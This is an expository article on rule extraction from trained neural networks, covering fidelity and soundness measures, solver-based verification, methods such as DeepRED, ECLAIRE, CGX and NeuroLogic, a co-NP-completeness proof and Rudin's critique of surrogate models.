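# Rule extraction from neural networks and its uses for verification and distillation

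## What rule extraction is and how an extracted rule is judged

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into explicit statements that a person can read or a program can check. A network stores the results of its training as numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can tell by looking at them how the network will respond to a given kind of input. A rule such as "if the pressure is above 3 and the valve is shut, the output is 'alarm'" describes part of that behaviour. Work on rule extraction began in the late 1980s, mostly as a way of explaining a network's decisions. Since then researchers have also used extracted rules to prove properties of networks and to build smaller models that can replace them. How useful a rule is for these purposes depends on whether it is true of the network or only of a simpler model that resembles it.

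### Networks and rules

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in the numbers from the layer before and passes new numbers on. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the final outputs fit a set of examples.

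If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give a total of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1 and counts as "on". The inputs 0.5 and 1 give a total of −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is "off". The outputs of a whole layer are ReLU(Wz + b), where z is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The last layer usually omits ReLU, and in a network that classifies inputs, the largest output decides the class.

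Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, use an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0.5) gives z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, then z₃ = 3 and z₄ = 0, and finally y₁ = 3 and y₂ = −6, so the network predicts class 1.

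Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is the input, N(x) is the network's output, φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the output, called the post-condition. The rule holds if no possible input satisfies φ while its output violates ψ. For example, the rule "if x₁ > 0, then y₁ > y₂" holds for the small network. When x₁ is positive, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be zero or less, so z₁ or z₂ is positive. That makes z₃ positive, so y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. Without the condition x₁ > 0, the rule is false, because at the input (−1, 0) both neurons of the first hidden layer are off and the two outputs tie at zero.

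A rule's conditions can take several forms. The simplest restricts individual inputs to intervals, which defines a box in input space. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, extracted such a rule from a network that models a robot arm. Under this rule, a position is safe, meaning that the arm does not hit the table, if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. A half-space condition uses a weighted sum of inputs, as in x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, which gives a boundary that can be slanted. An M-of-N condition requires at least M of N listed conditions to be true. For example, "2 of {a, not b, c}" is short for "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)", and the difference in length grows quickly as the list gets longer.

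A decision tree is another way to write a set of rules. Each branching point tests something about the input, and each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule whose condition combines all the tests along that path. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree always gives exactly one answer, whereas a loose collection of rules may give none or several that conflict.

For sequences, such as text or a log of events, the extracted rule is usually a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, an automaton that switches between the states "even" and "odd" on every 1 and stays put on every 0 recognises strings with an even number of 1s. Baron's early survey, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, lists automata among the things one can extract from a network. A rule's condition can also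 concern a hidden layer instead of the input. It can be an activation pattern, for instance, which specifies which of the chosen neurons are on and which are off.

### Reading the neurons or querying the network

Decompositional methods extract rules from individual neurons. For each neuron, they search for combinations of incoming signals that turn it on, write each combination as a rule, and chain the rules together until they link the network's inputs to its outputs. This search becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows, because a neuron with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, over a million for n = 20. Pedagogical methods ignore the neurons and instead feed inputs to the network, record its outputs, and fit rules to the results. They work on any model, but their rules are based only on the inputs tried.

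El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods, all but three of which aim to describe a network's overall behaviour rather than a single decision. They use a further class, "eclectic", for methods that use the network's internals but produce rules directly from input to output. The boundaries between classes are not sharp, and Thrun's method is eclectic according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues but pedagogical according to Zilke. A method's class is also a poor guide to its reliability, since many decompositional methods begin by approximating every neuron as either fully on or fully off.

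### The first decade

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988, but the idea was already present in Stephen Gallant's MACIE, an expert system (a program that gives diagnoses as a specialist would) that used a small network instead of hand-written rules. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, noted that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though its knowledge base contained none. In one of his examples, MACIE chooses whichever of three conclusions has the largest weighted sum. Once the input V2 is known to be true, conclusion G3 leads conclusion G2 by 7, and the two inputs still unknown can change that gap by at most 2, so "if V2, then not G2" follows from the weights alone. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*,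 worked with networks that had thousands of links. They built a network from textbook rules about DNA, trained it on examples and extracted the corrected rules. Their method groups links of similar weight, replaces each weight with its group's average, drops the groups that make no difference, readjusts the biases and writes each neuron as an M-of-N rule. For example, they reduce a neuron with four incoming links of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1 to "2 of these 3", where the three are the inputs with weight 6.1.

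Averaging the weights alters the network, so the resulting rules describe something close to the original. In 1995 Thrun tried to extract rules he could prove, using validity interval analysis. This method gives each neuron an interval in which its output must lie, then uses linear programming, which optimises under linear constraints, to remove values that conflict with the weights. To test the rule "every input in this box belongs to class C", Thrun adds the opposite assumption about the output. If the intervals then contradict one another, no exception exists and the rule holds for the network itself. In the same year, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, gave the field its standard taxonomy. It compares methods by the form of their rules, how much of the network's internal structure they use, the quality of the rules, the complexity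 of the algorithm and its portability to other networks. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik (1996), presented TREPAN, a pedagogical method that grows a decision tree. At each branching point, TREPAN generates random inputs that satisfy all the tests above it and queries the network for their classes, so it never runs short of examples for choosing the next test. In his thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven applied TREPAN to an exchange-rate forecaster and an elevator controller. Interest faded afterwards, and *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, by Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), observes that the methods of the 1990s suited small datasets, coped badly with deeper networks and often approximated them unfaithfully.

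### Measures of quality

Accuracy is the share of tested inputs on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. On the four datasets that Craven and Shavlik tried, the fidelity of TREPAN's trees ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The lowest figure was for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. On that task the network was right on 90.6% of test examples and the tree on 87.6%, so the tree was correct slightly more often than it agreed with the network. Such a tree can be a good classifier but may mislead someone who wants to know what the network does.

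An average can also hide where the disagreements fall. On a second DNA task, Towell and Shavlik found that their rules matched the network on 93% of training examples. The match was 95% on examples the network classified correctly but only 31% on those it got wrong. The network probably made few errors on examples it had trained on, so the 31% may rest on a small number of cases. Still, the lower match on errors is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a network's mistakes by studying its rules.

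Support is the number or share of inputs that satisfy a rule's condition. A rule that covers two inputs in ten thousand may be true but of little use. Rule-set size, usually a count of rules and their conditions, is a rough measure of readability, and it depends on what is counted. On a task of finding protein-coding DNA, an ordinary decision tree learned directly from the data had 155 branching points on average, while TREPAN's had 10 and was slightly more accurate (91.4% against 90.3%). But TREPAN's branching points hold M-of-N conditions, and when Craven and Shavlik counted every symbol, the gap narrowed to 155 against 36.

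Soundness, unlike the other measures, is all or nothing. A rule is sound if every input that satisfies its condition, tested or not, also satisfies its post-condition. Thrun's rules for the robot arm were sound, but even a large number of them did not cover the whole space of joint positions. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of it, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved and the rules are boxes, so no finite number of rules can completely fill the region inside it. Thrun doubted that every network has a compact and accurate rule set, writing that "Neural networks are their own best description." Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, reaches a similar view through logic. He argues that in most cases some symbolic system can match a network as closely as one likes, but that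 system may be no easier to read than the network.

*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that rules for one input and its surroundings are easier to keep faithful than rules meant for all inputs, because their claims are narrower.

### Teachers, students and 960 inputs out of 1,000

When a simpler model learns to reproduce a network's answers, the network is called the teacher and the simpler model the student. TREPAN's tree is a student that learns from the classes the teacher chooses. A teacher usually also computes a probability for each class. For a blurred handwritten digit, it may assign 0.70 to "5", 0.25 to "3" and 0.05 to everything else. Training the student on those probabilities conveys that the image was nearly a 3, which the label "5" alone does not. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reserve the word distillation for training on such probabilities. Many people use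 it for any procedure that produces a smaller or faster model from a trained network's behaviour, and that looser sense is more useful here.

If a student agrees with its teacher on 960 of 1,000 test inputs, its fidelity is 96%. If those inputs are a random sample of the ones the two models will receive in use, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 95% and 97%. That estimate is enough for many purposes.

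The 40 disagreements show that the two models are not equivalent. They may also be concentrated in one type of input. If 50 of the test inputs are night-time images, all 40 disagreements could be among them, and the student would then match its teacher on only 20% of night-time images while scoring 96% overall. Fidelity also doesn't determine accuracy. If the teacher is right on 950 of the 1,000 inputs, the student could be right on anywhere from 910 to 990, depending on whether it disagrees with the teacher's correct answers or with its errors. The fidelity estimate also doesn't apply to inputs from a different source, especially inputs chosen to cause trouble.

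Even a perfect fidelity score on a sample does not prove that the extracted rule matches the network on every input. If the two agree on all 1,000 sampled inputs, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 disagreements per million inputs. Sampling more inputs lowers this bound but never to zero, and a network with continuous inputs always has infinitely many untested points.

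### What a solver adds

Covering the untested points requires a proof. A solver such as Reluplex or Marabou takes a network and a proposed rule and searches for an input that satisfies the condition but violates the post-condition. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe three possible outcomes. The solver may establish that no such input exists, so the rule holds; it may return a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once; or it may stop without an answer. For the small network above, a solver would prove "if x₁ > 0, then y₁ > y₂" and would refute the version without the condition by returning a point such as (−1, 0).

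ReLU makes the third outcome common enough to matter. For any fixed setting of which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function that linear programming can handle quickly. But k neurons allow up to 2ᵏ settings, and Wurm proved that checking rules is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster solvers replace ReLU with straight lines above and below it wherever a neuron could be either on or off. Any proof they find is valid, but the bounds may be too loose to prove a true rule. Thrun had already noted this weakness in his own method, which handles the layers one at a time. Extraction and solving are now often combined. For example, *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that extracts rules from neurons' on and off states, can use Marabou to check them.

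The rule that people most often want to prove is that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For an input x, the condition is that every input value stays within ε of its original value, and the post-condition is that the class stays the same. The largest ε for which this holds is the robustness radius of x. For the small network at the input (1, 0), counting a tie as a change, the radius is 1, because any smaller shift in the two inputs keeps x₁ positive and a shift of exactly 1 can reach (0, 0), where the outputs tie. In large networks the exact radius is usually too hard to compute, so people look for lower and upper bounds. A proof for some ε shows that the radius is at least ε. An adversarial input, which closely resembles x but which the network gets wrong, shows that the radius is smaller than the distance from x to that input.

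### Whose guarantee

Extracted rules have four main uses in this field: certifying robustness, finding adversarial inputs, splitting a hard proof into easier ones, and training student models. These uses do not all give guarantees about the same object. To certify robustness, one extracts a rule that marks out a region of inputs and has a solver prove the rule on the network's own weights, so the result is about the network. If the solver finds a counterexample instead, that result is also about the network, and the counterexample is a candidate adversarial input. To split a proof, one finds a condition on a hidden layer, then proves that the inputs of interest satisfy the condition and that the condition implies the desired output. Both results and their combination are about the original network.

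A property proved for a student may not hold for the network it imitates. Suppose a solver proves that a decision tree trained to imitate a driving network never outputs "accelerate" when an obstacle is within 5 metres. That proof is enough if the tree replaces the network in the car. If the network stays, the proof applies to it only on inputs where the two agree, and a fidelity of 96% doesn't identify those inputs. One could try to prove that the two agree on every input with an obstacle within 5 metres, but that requires analysing the network's own weights, and it may be simpler to check the property on the network directly.

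Some researchers avoid the problem by changing what they train. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training always leaves a fidelity gap, and proposes networks whose neurons are formulas of a many-valued logic when their weights meet certain conditions. Anything proved about the formula is then true of the network, because the two are the same function. The network has to be built and trained this way from the start, so the approach doesn't help with networks already in use.

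## Rule sets that replace a whole network

The most ambitious way to extract rules from a network already in use is to produce one rule set that answers every input and could replace the network. TREPAN did this by querying the network from outside. Most methods that read the neurons could handle only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended one of those methods, CRED, to networks of any depth. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presented ECLAIRE, which does the same job with far fewer rules on most tasks.

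### DeepRED, one layer at a time

DeepRED handles one output class at a time and works backwards from the output.

1. It feeds the training inputs to the network and records every neuron's output. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer. One path through this tree might read "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1", where h₁ and h₂ are neuron outputs.
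2. Each test on such a path becomes a new yes-or-no question. For "h₂ > 0.5", DeepRED marks which training inputs pass the test and trains another tree to predict those marks from the layer before. It repeats this down to the network's inputs.
3. It now has rules linking each layer to the next, and it substitutes them into one another until only conditions on the inputs remain. Along the way it deletes rules that contradict themselves, such as "i₁ < 0.1 and i₁ > 0.2", and conditions that add nothing.

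The substitution can cause trouble by multiplying the number of rules. In an example that Zilke and colleagues take from CRED, "h₂ > 0.5" is true in three cases: when i₀ > 0.5, when i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = a, and when i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b. If "h₁ ≤ 0.6" is true in two cases, a rule that requires both conditions becomes 3 × 2 = 6 rules, one for each combination of cases.

Deeper networks repeat this multiplication at each layer. Suppose every test has three cases and every case contains two tests. One rule with two tests then becomes 3² = 9 rules with four tests each. At the next layer down, each of the nine becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, which makes 729 rules with eight tests each, and one more layer gives about 4.8 million. The program will discard many of these because their tests contradict each other, but it has to generate them first.

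Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, with various settings. Of these runs, 65 failed, 54 because they exceeded the memory limit of 10,000 MB and 11 because they exceeded the time limit of 24 hours. The hardest case was a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from other digits, for which 4 of 21 runs succeeded. It has 784 inputs and two hidden layers, of ten and five neurons. All four successful runs relied on first removing pixels whose loss only slightly reduced the network's accuracy.

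DeepRED's best result came from a network that the researchers built by hand to compute whether an odd number of its eight yes-or-no inputs are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED extracted 128 rules that also matched the network on the other 106. The rules and the network are therefore provably the same function, which a fidelity score can almost never establish. An ordinary decision tree trained on the network's outputs did no better than chance. DeepRED succeeded because this network combines its inputs in pairs, so the examples only had to include every combination within each pair. However, each of the 128 rules has eight conditions, and a reader might never notice that all 1,024 conditions together mean "an odd number are on".

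On two other artificial tasks, DeepRED beat the ordinary tree when the correct answer depended on comparing inputs, which is awkward to express as tests on single inputs, but did worse when a tree could express the answer easily. More training data sometimes lowered DeepRED's fidelity, and Zilke and colleagues had no explanation for this.

### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

REM-D, a method designed for clinical data, came between the two. It grows trees with C5.0 instead of the older C4.5. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it as merging rules as soon as it generates them, whereas DeepRED first extracts the rules for all layers. This saves memory, but the number of rules still multiplies.

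For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from that layer's outputs. If a path in this tree predicts class 1 when "h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6", ECLAIRE marks the training inputs that satisfy the entire condition. It then trains a second tree to predict those marks directly from the network's inputs, without linking one hidden layer to another. Every path in the second tree that ends in "yes" becomes a final rule for class 1.

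Rule counts now add up across layers instead of multiplying. If a network has three hidden layers with ten rules each, and every rule turns into three rules about the inputs, the total is 90 rules. A fourth such layer would add 30. With C5.0, the worst-case running time grows in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training inputs and m the size of the widest layer. Doubling the training data can therefore make the running time eight times longer, which is slow but far better than exponential growth. The layers don't depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel.

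ECLAIRE also involves fewer approximations. Each of its rules depends on two trained trees, regardless of the network's depth, while DeepRED needs one tree for every step between layers. Odense had warned that errors in one layer's rules compound in the next. If four steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. In Odense's experiments with M-of-N rules, generally only a network's final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate.

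ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and predicts the class with the most matching rules, or gives a default answer if none match. A rule such as "if the input is in this box, then class 1" may therefore not hold even for the rule set's own predictions, because other rules can outvote it.

### Six tasks compared

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D (a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0) and with two plain C5.0 rule sets, one trained on the correct labels and the other, PedC5.0, on the network's predictions. They ran the experiments on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and stopped any run that took more than six hours.

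In the XOR task, each input is ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. In MB-ER and MB-HIST, the task is to predict the type of a breast tumour from the activity of about 1,000 genes. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle-physics tasks with 19,020 and 130,065 examples. In Letters, the task is to identify which of 26 capital letters an image shows. The figures are averages over five splits of the data.

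| Task | Method | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Time (s) | Memory (MB) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | C5.0 | 52.6 | – | 0.1 | 38 | 1 |
| | PedC5.0 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 0.2 | 308 | 1 |
| | DeepRED | 87.3 | 88.1 | 391 | 20,393 | 9,150 |
| | REM-D | 88.4 | 88.2 | 116 | 758 | 3,337 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.8 | 91.4 | 4 | 524 | 87 |
| MB-ER | C5.0 | 91.1 | – | 20 | 304 | 18 |
| | PedC5.0 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 21 | 1,661 | 22 |
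| | DeepRED | 92.0 | 92.3 | 329 | 13,262 | 4,141 |
| | REM-D | 91.9 | 92.3 | 155 | 7,346 | 1,573 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.1 | 94.7 | 61 | 9,519 | 48 |
| MB-HIST | C5.0 | 89.7 | – | 16 | 292 | 8 |
| | PedC5.0 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 17 | 311 | 13 |
| | DeepRED | 88.9 | 89.3 | 523 | 1,818 | 599 |
| | REM-D | 89.4 | 89.4 | 129 | 11,711 | 71 |
| | ECLAIRE | 88.9 | 89.4 | 54 | 4,754 | 30 |
| MAGIC | C5.0 | 81.6 | – | 2 | 82 | 33 |
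| | PedC5.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 3 | 890 | 58 |
| | DeepRED | 78.7 | 81.0 | 708 | 11,730 | 5,143 |
| | REM-D | 78.6 | 81.1 | 356 | 8,519 | 3,617 |
| | ECLAIRE | 84.6 | 87.4 | 58 | 1,278 | 396 |
| MiniBooNE | C5.0 | 91.7 | – | 87 | 326 | 114 |
| | PedC5.0 | 91.5 | 94.1 | 87 | 17,608 | 151 |
| | DeepRED | 84.2 | 86.4 | 3,983 | 22,378 | 263 |
| | REM-D | 85.2 | 87.3 | 2,981 | 19,958 | 1,183 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4 | 94.6 | 2,931 | 3,556 | 1,485 |
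| Letters | C5.0 | 63.1 | – | 4 | 1,255 | 469 |
| | PedC5.0 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 5 | 1,510 | 468 |
| | DeepRED | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2,849 | 46,060 | 16,203 |
| | REM-D | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1,577 | 37,918 | 13,144 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7 | 55.7 | 473 | 2,802 | 1,219 |

ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than DeepRED and REM-D on five tasks and tied with REM-D on MB-HIST. It was faster than both on every task, though only barely on MiniBooNE. It produced more rules on MiniBooNE because the older methods had to stop growing their trees very early to finish, which lowered their fidelity by more than seven points. On Letters, the older methods scored about 4%, which is what random guessing among 26 letters would give.

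DeepRED extracted an average of 9,150 rules on XOR over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 16,010, so one or two of the runs must have produced most of the rules. ECLAIRE averaged 87 rules, with a standard deviation of 16. REM-D's developers had suspected that such variation arises because some trained networks are harder to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute it to substitution, because small changes in the data can produce quite different trees and the multiplication during substitution magnifies the difference.

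For each method, the researchers tried several settings and reported the one that did best on the test data, which inflates all the scores. The memory column is unreliable because REM-D's average of 758 MB on XOR comes with a standard deviation of 14,174 MB, which is impossible for five non-negative measurements. On MB-HIST, 91.3% of tumours belong to one type, so always predicting that type would be more accurate than every method in the table.

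PedC5.0 is the most useful comparison for ECLAIRE because it ignores the hidden layers. Except on XOR, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two points higher than PedC5.0's, and on Letters it was lower. ECLAIRE also needed two to ten times as many rules and took roughly three to a hundred times as long. The choice of tree-growing algorithm mattered more. With CART in place of C5.0, a tree trained only on the network's predictions reached 85.2% fidelity on Letters, and ECLAIRE reached 85.3%. A variant of ECLAIRE that also treats the inputs as a layer reached 88.8%, with about 4,800 rules.

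Even the large gap on XOR had little to do with the hidden layers. C5.0 chooses one test at a time, and it stops immediately on XOR because no single test on the first or second number helps predict the class. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the trees with column generation, a linear-programming technique that can search a vast number of possible conditions without listing them all. Its method, CGX, also penalises every extra rule and condition. Using only the network's answers, CGX reached 92.4% fidelity on XOR with fewer than four rules on average.

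A second version of CGX then searches the hidden layers for conditions that predict where the first rule set disagrees with the network, and keeps a new rule only if it improves fidelity. The search did not improve fidelity on XOR, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points on four other tasks. On MAGIC, the final set had about 7 rules and 91.5% fidelity, compared with 392 rules and 87.4% for ECLAIRE in the same experiment. Unlike ECLAIRE, CGX also produces the same rules every time it runs on the same network.

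### Rules from class-specific neurons and rules by evolution

Geng and colleagues' method, NeuroLogic, extracts rules without translating every layer. For each class, it finds the neurons in one chosen layer that are activated by at least 95% of the class's training inputs, and discards any that also meet this criterion for another class. It then finds the neurons in the preceding layer that contribute most to the remaining ones, and gives each a threshold that separates the class from the rest as well as possible. Each threshold defines a true-or-false condition, such as "neuron 4 is above its threshold". NeuroLogic records which combinations of these conditions occur among the class's training inputs and joins them with "or".

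In a small network these conditions lie in the first hidden layer, where each is a half-space condition on the inputs, so this last step needs no approximation. The paper's example is a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons that tells three species of iris apart. In the second layer, five neurons were specific to *setosa* and two to *virginica*. None were specific to *versicolor*, so a rule has to recognise that species by the absence of the others' features. For ResNet, a large image classifier, NeuroLogic works on the final layer, and people name what they see in the image regions that matter. One resulting rule identifies dogs by "nose", "legs" and "ears". This rule is easy to read, but no solver can check it because "nose" has no definition in terms of pixels.

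*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets instead of growing trees. It starts with a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and mutates them over 200 generations, and favours those that most often match the network. The rules can compare two inputs with each other or raise an input to a power. The researchers tried this on three medical datasets, training the network on patients with typical values and holding back those with extreme values as a separate test.

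Their result tables give accuracy against the correct diagnoses, but we can also infer something about fidelity from them. With the middle 80% of the breast-cancer data, the network was right on every typical test patient and the rules on 94.7%, so the rules agreed with the network on 94.7%. On patients with extreme values, the network was right on 75.9% and the rules on 90.9%. Two models whose accuracies differ by 15 points must disagree on at least 15% of cases, so fidelity was at most 85%. The rules were more accurate than the network on extreme patients in seven of nine comparisons, which makes them a poor guide to how the network classifies such patients.

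When the researchers also rewarded short rule sets, the average size for this dataset fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, and accuracy on typical patients stayed at 94.7%. They also evolved rules without the original data, using random inputs that the network had labelled. Accuracy on typical breast-cancer patients then fell by 2 to 7.5 points, depending on the split. Random inputs include many combinations of values that no patient has. The network's answers for these combinations are often arbitrary, and reproducing them takes up part of the rules' limited size.

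### What a full check would cost

All these fidelity figures come from samples. Wurm proved that checking a rule on every possible input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can verify quickly. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class, so a method that solved every case of it quickly could be used to solve every other co-NP problem quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists.

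Wurm's proof shows that anyone who could check rules quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three parts, and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Wurm turns the list into a network and a rule. The construction uses the function

clip(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)),

which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, turns smaller ones into 0 and larger ones into 1.

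- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, which feeds two neurons, clip(2x − 1) for "true" and clip(1 − 2x) for "false". At x = 1 they output 1 and 0, at x = 0 they output 0 and 1, and they are never both positive.
- Each clause becomes a neuron that adds up the three neurons for its parts and clips the total.
- The output is ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1)), where c₁ to c_q are the clause neurons. It reaches 1 only if all q clause neurons equal 1.

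The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". For the two clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", the input (1, 0, 0) sets both clause neurons to 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule fails. This counterexample also solves the 3SAT problem, with a true and b and c false.

If the 3SAT problem has no solution, the rule holds. Take any input and round each number to 0 or 1. Some clause must be false for the rounded values, so its three neurons output 0 for the original input as well. The neuron for that clause is therefore 0, the other clause neurons add up to at most q − 1, and the output is 0. So the rule holds exactly when the clauses have no solution.

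The certificate for a failed rule lists which ReLU neurons are on for some counterexample and which side of each boundary in the rule the counterexample falls on. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether an input matching the list exists, but finding the right list is hard. Rules with intervals, half-spaces or M-of-N conditions are all equally hard in this sense, and so are rules such as "raising this input never changes the answer away from class 1".

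ECLAIRE's network for the MAGIC task has 112 ReLU neurons, which can be on or off in 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations. This is a worst case rather than a forecast of the running time, because most combinations cannot occur and a good solver rules out huge numbers of them at once. But ECLAIRE extracted 396 rules from this network, and each would need its own check. The networks for the other five tasks use curved functions instead of ReLU. Wurm's result does not cover these functions, and solvers built for ReLU cannot handle them exactly.

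The whole rule set has 87.4% fidelity, so it disagrees with the network on 12.6% of the test data. These counterexamples are enough to show that the two are not equivalent, without using a solver.

A solver could show which individual rules are true of the network, but probably few are, because each rule restricts only a few input features. On MB-ER, an average ECLAIRE rule has fewer than three conditions, so it applies to every combination of values of the other 997 or more genes. Hardly any of those combinations occur in a patient.

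Wurm also asked whether a rule set on its own is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. It is consistent if some network could satisfy all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. A set extracted without error is consistent because the original network satisfies it, so a contradiction proves that at least one rule is false. Both questions are co-NP-hard for interval, half-space and M-of-N rules, so they are at least as hard as checking a rule. For rules of ECLAIRE's kind, contradictions are easy to find, because two rules with different classes conflict whenever their boxes overlap. Gaps are harder to find, because finding one can require solving a 3SAT problem, in which each clause rules out one box of inputs and any input outside all the boxes is a solution.

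A set of rules that specify only the direction in which an output moves is always consistent and never exhaustive, because a network that always gives the same output obeys every such rule.

Wurm's last theorem states that if a finite set of interval, half-space and M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive, the only network that satisfies it computes a constant. If a network's output varies, there is a small box of inputs where the output varies and where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly within that box gives a different network, but every output it produces there is one that the original also produced there, so the new network satisfies the same rules. The theorem is about exact numerical outputs. Rules can still determine the predicted class for every input, as they do when a ReLU network is converted exactly into a decision structure,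 though that structure may be enormous.

### Rudin's objection

*Explaining Explanations* (2018), one of several works to question surrogates, cautions that extracted rules may not be truly faithful to the network. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more sharply that a surrogate misdescribes the network whenever the two disagree, and that a person reading the surrogate cannot tell when this happens. She concluded, as *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* recounts, that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in themselves. ECLAIRE's 94.7% fidelity on MB-ER, the highest in the table, still means that its rules misdescribe the network for about one patient in 19.

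Hemker and colleagues point out that when inputs are correlated, a surrogate may match the network's answers while relying on different inputs. If two genes nearly always rise together, the network might use one and the rules the other, and the difference would show only in a patient in whom one gene rose without the other. CGX's ranking of the inputs was closer to the network's than ECLAIRE's was, but the network's ranking came from LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods that are themselves approximations.

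If the rules replace the network, they can no longer misdescribe it. Some researchers go further and compile such rules into small, fast models. On MAGIC, the replacement would lower accuracy only slightly, since the network was right on 86.3% of test examples and ECLAIRE's rules on 84.6%. On Letters, the network scored 95%, while the best rule set scored 89.8% and had about 4,800 rules, too many to read. Training a network first may help even when rules are the goal. Kodavanti and colleagues found that, on typical patients, rules evolved from the network's answers were more accurate than rules evolved from the original labels in seven of nine comparisons, though by 2.4 points or less. They suggest that the network smooths out errors in the labels.

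Łukasiewicz networks meet Rudin's objection because the network is itself a logical formula. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then clips the total to between 0 and 1, and training pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. A neuron with two inputs x and y, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1 outputs max(0, x + y − 1). This is the definition of "and" in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0, the neuron outputs min(1, x + y), which is the definition of "or".

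*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the layer's output. Each neuron that combines the two has two weights of 1, so it computes exactly "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0, at any depth. On MONK-3, a standard artificial task about describing robots, training produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which classified 97.2% of examples correctly. The formula describes the network exactly, so the network misclassifies the same 2.8% of examples.

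The extraction is exact only when a neuron's weights are whole numbers and its bias fits one of the permitted patterns. When the bias doesn't fit, the method substitutes the closest formula it can find, and the rules no longer match the network exactly. Of three training methods tried on six small datasets, one always reached whole-number weights, and another did so consistently but failed when many inputs mattered at once.

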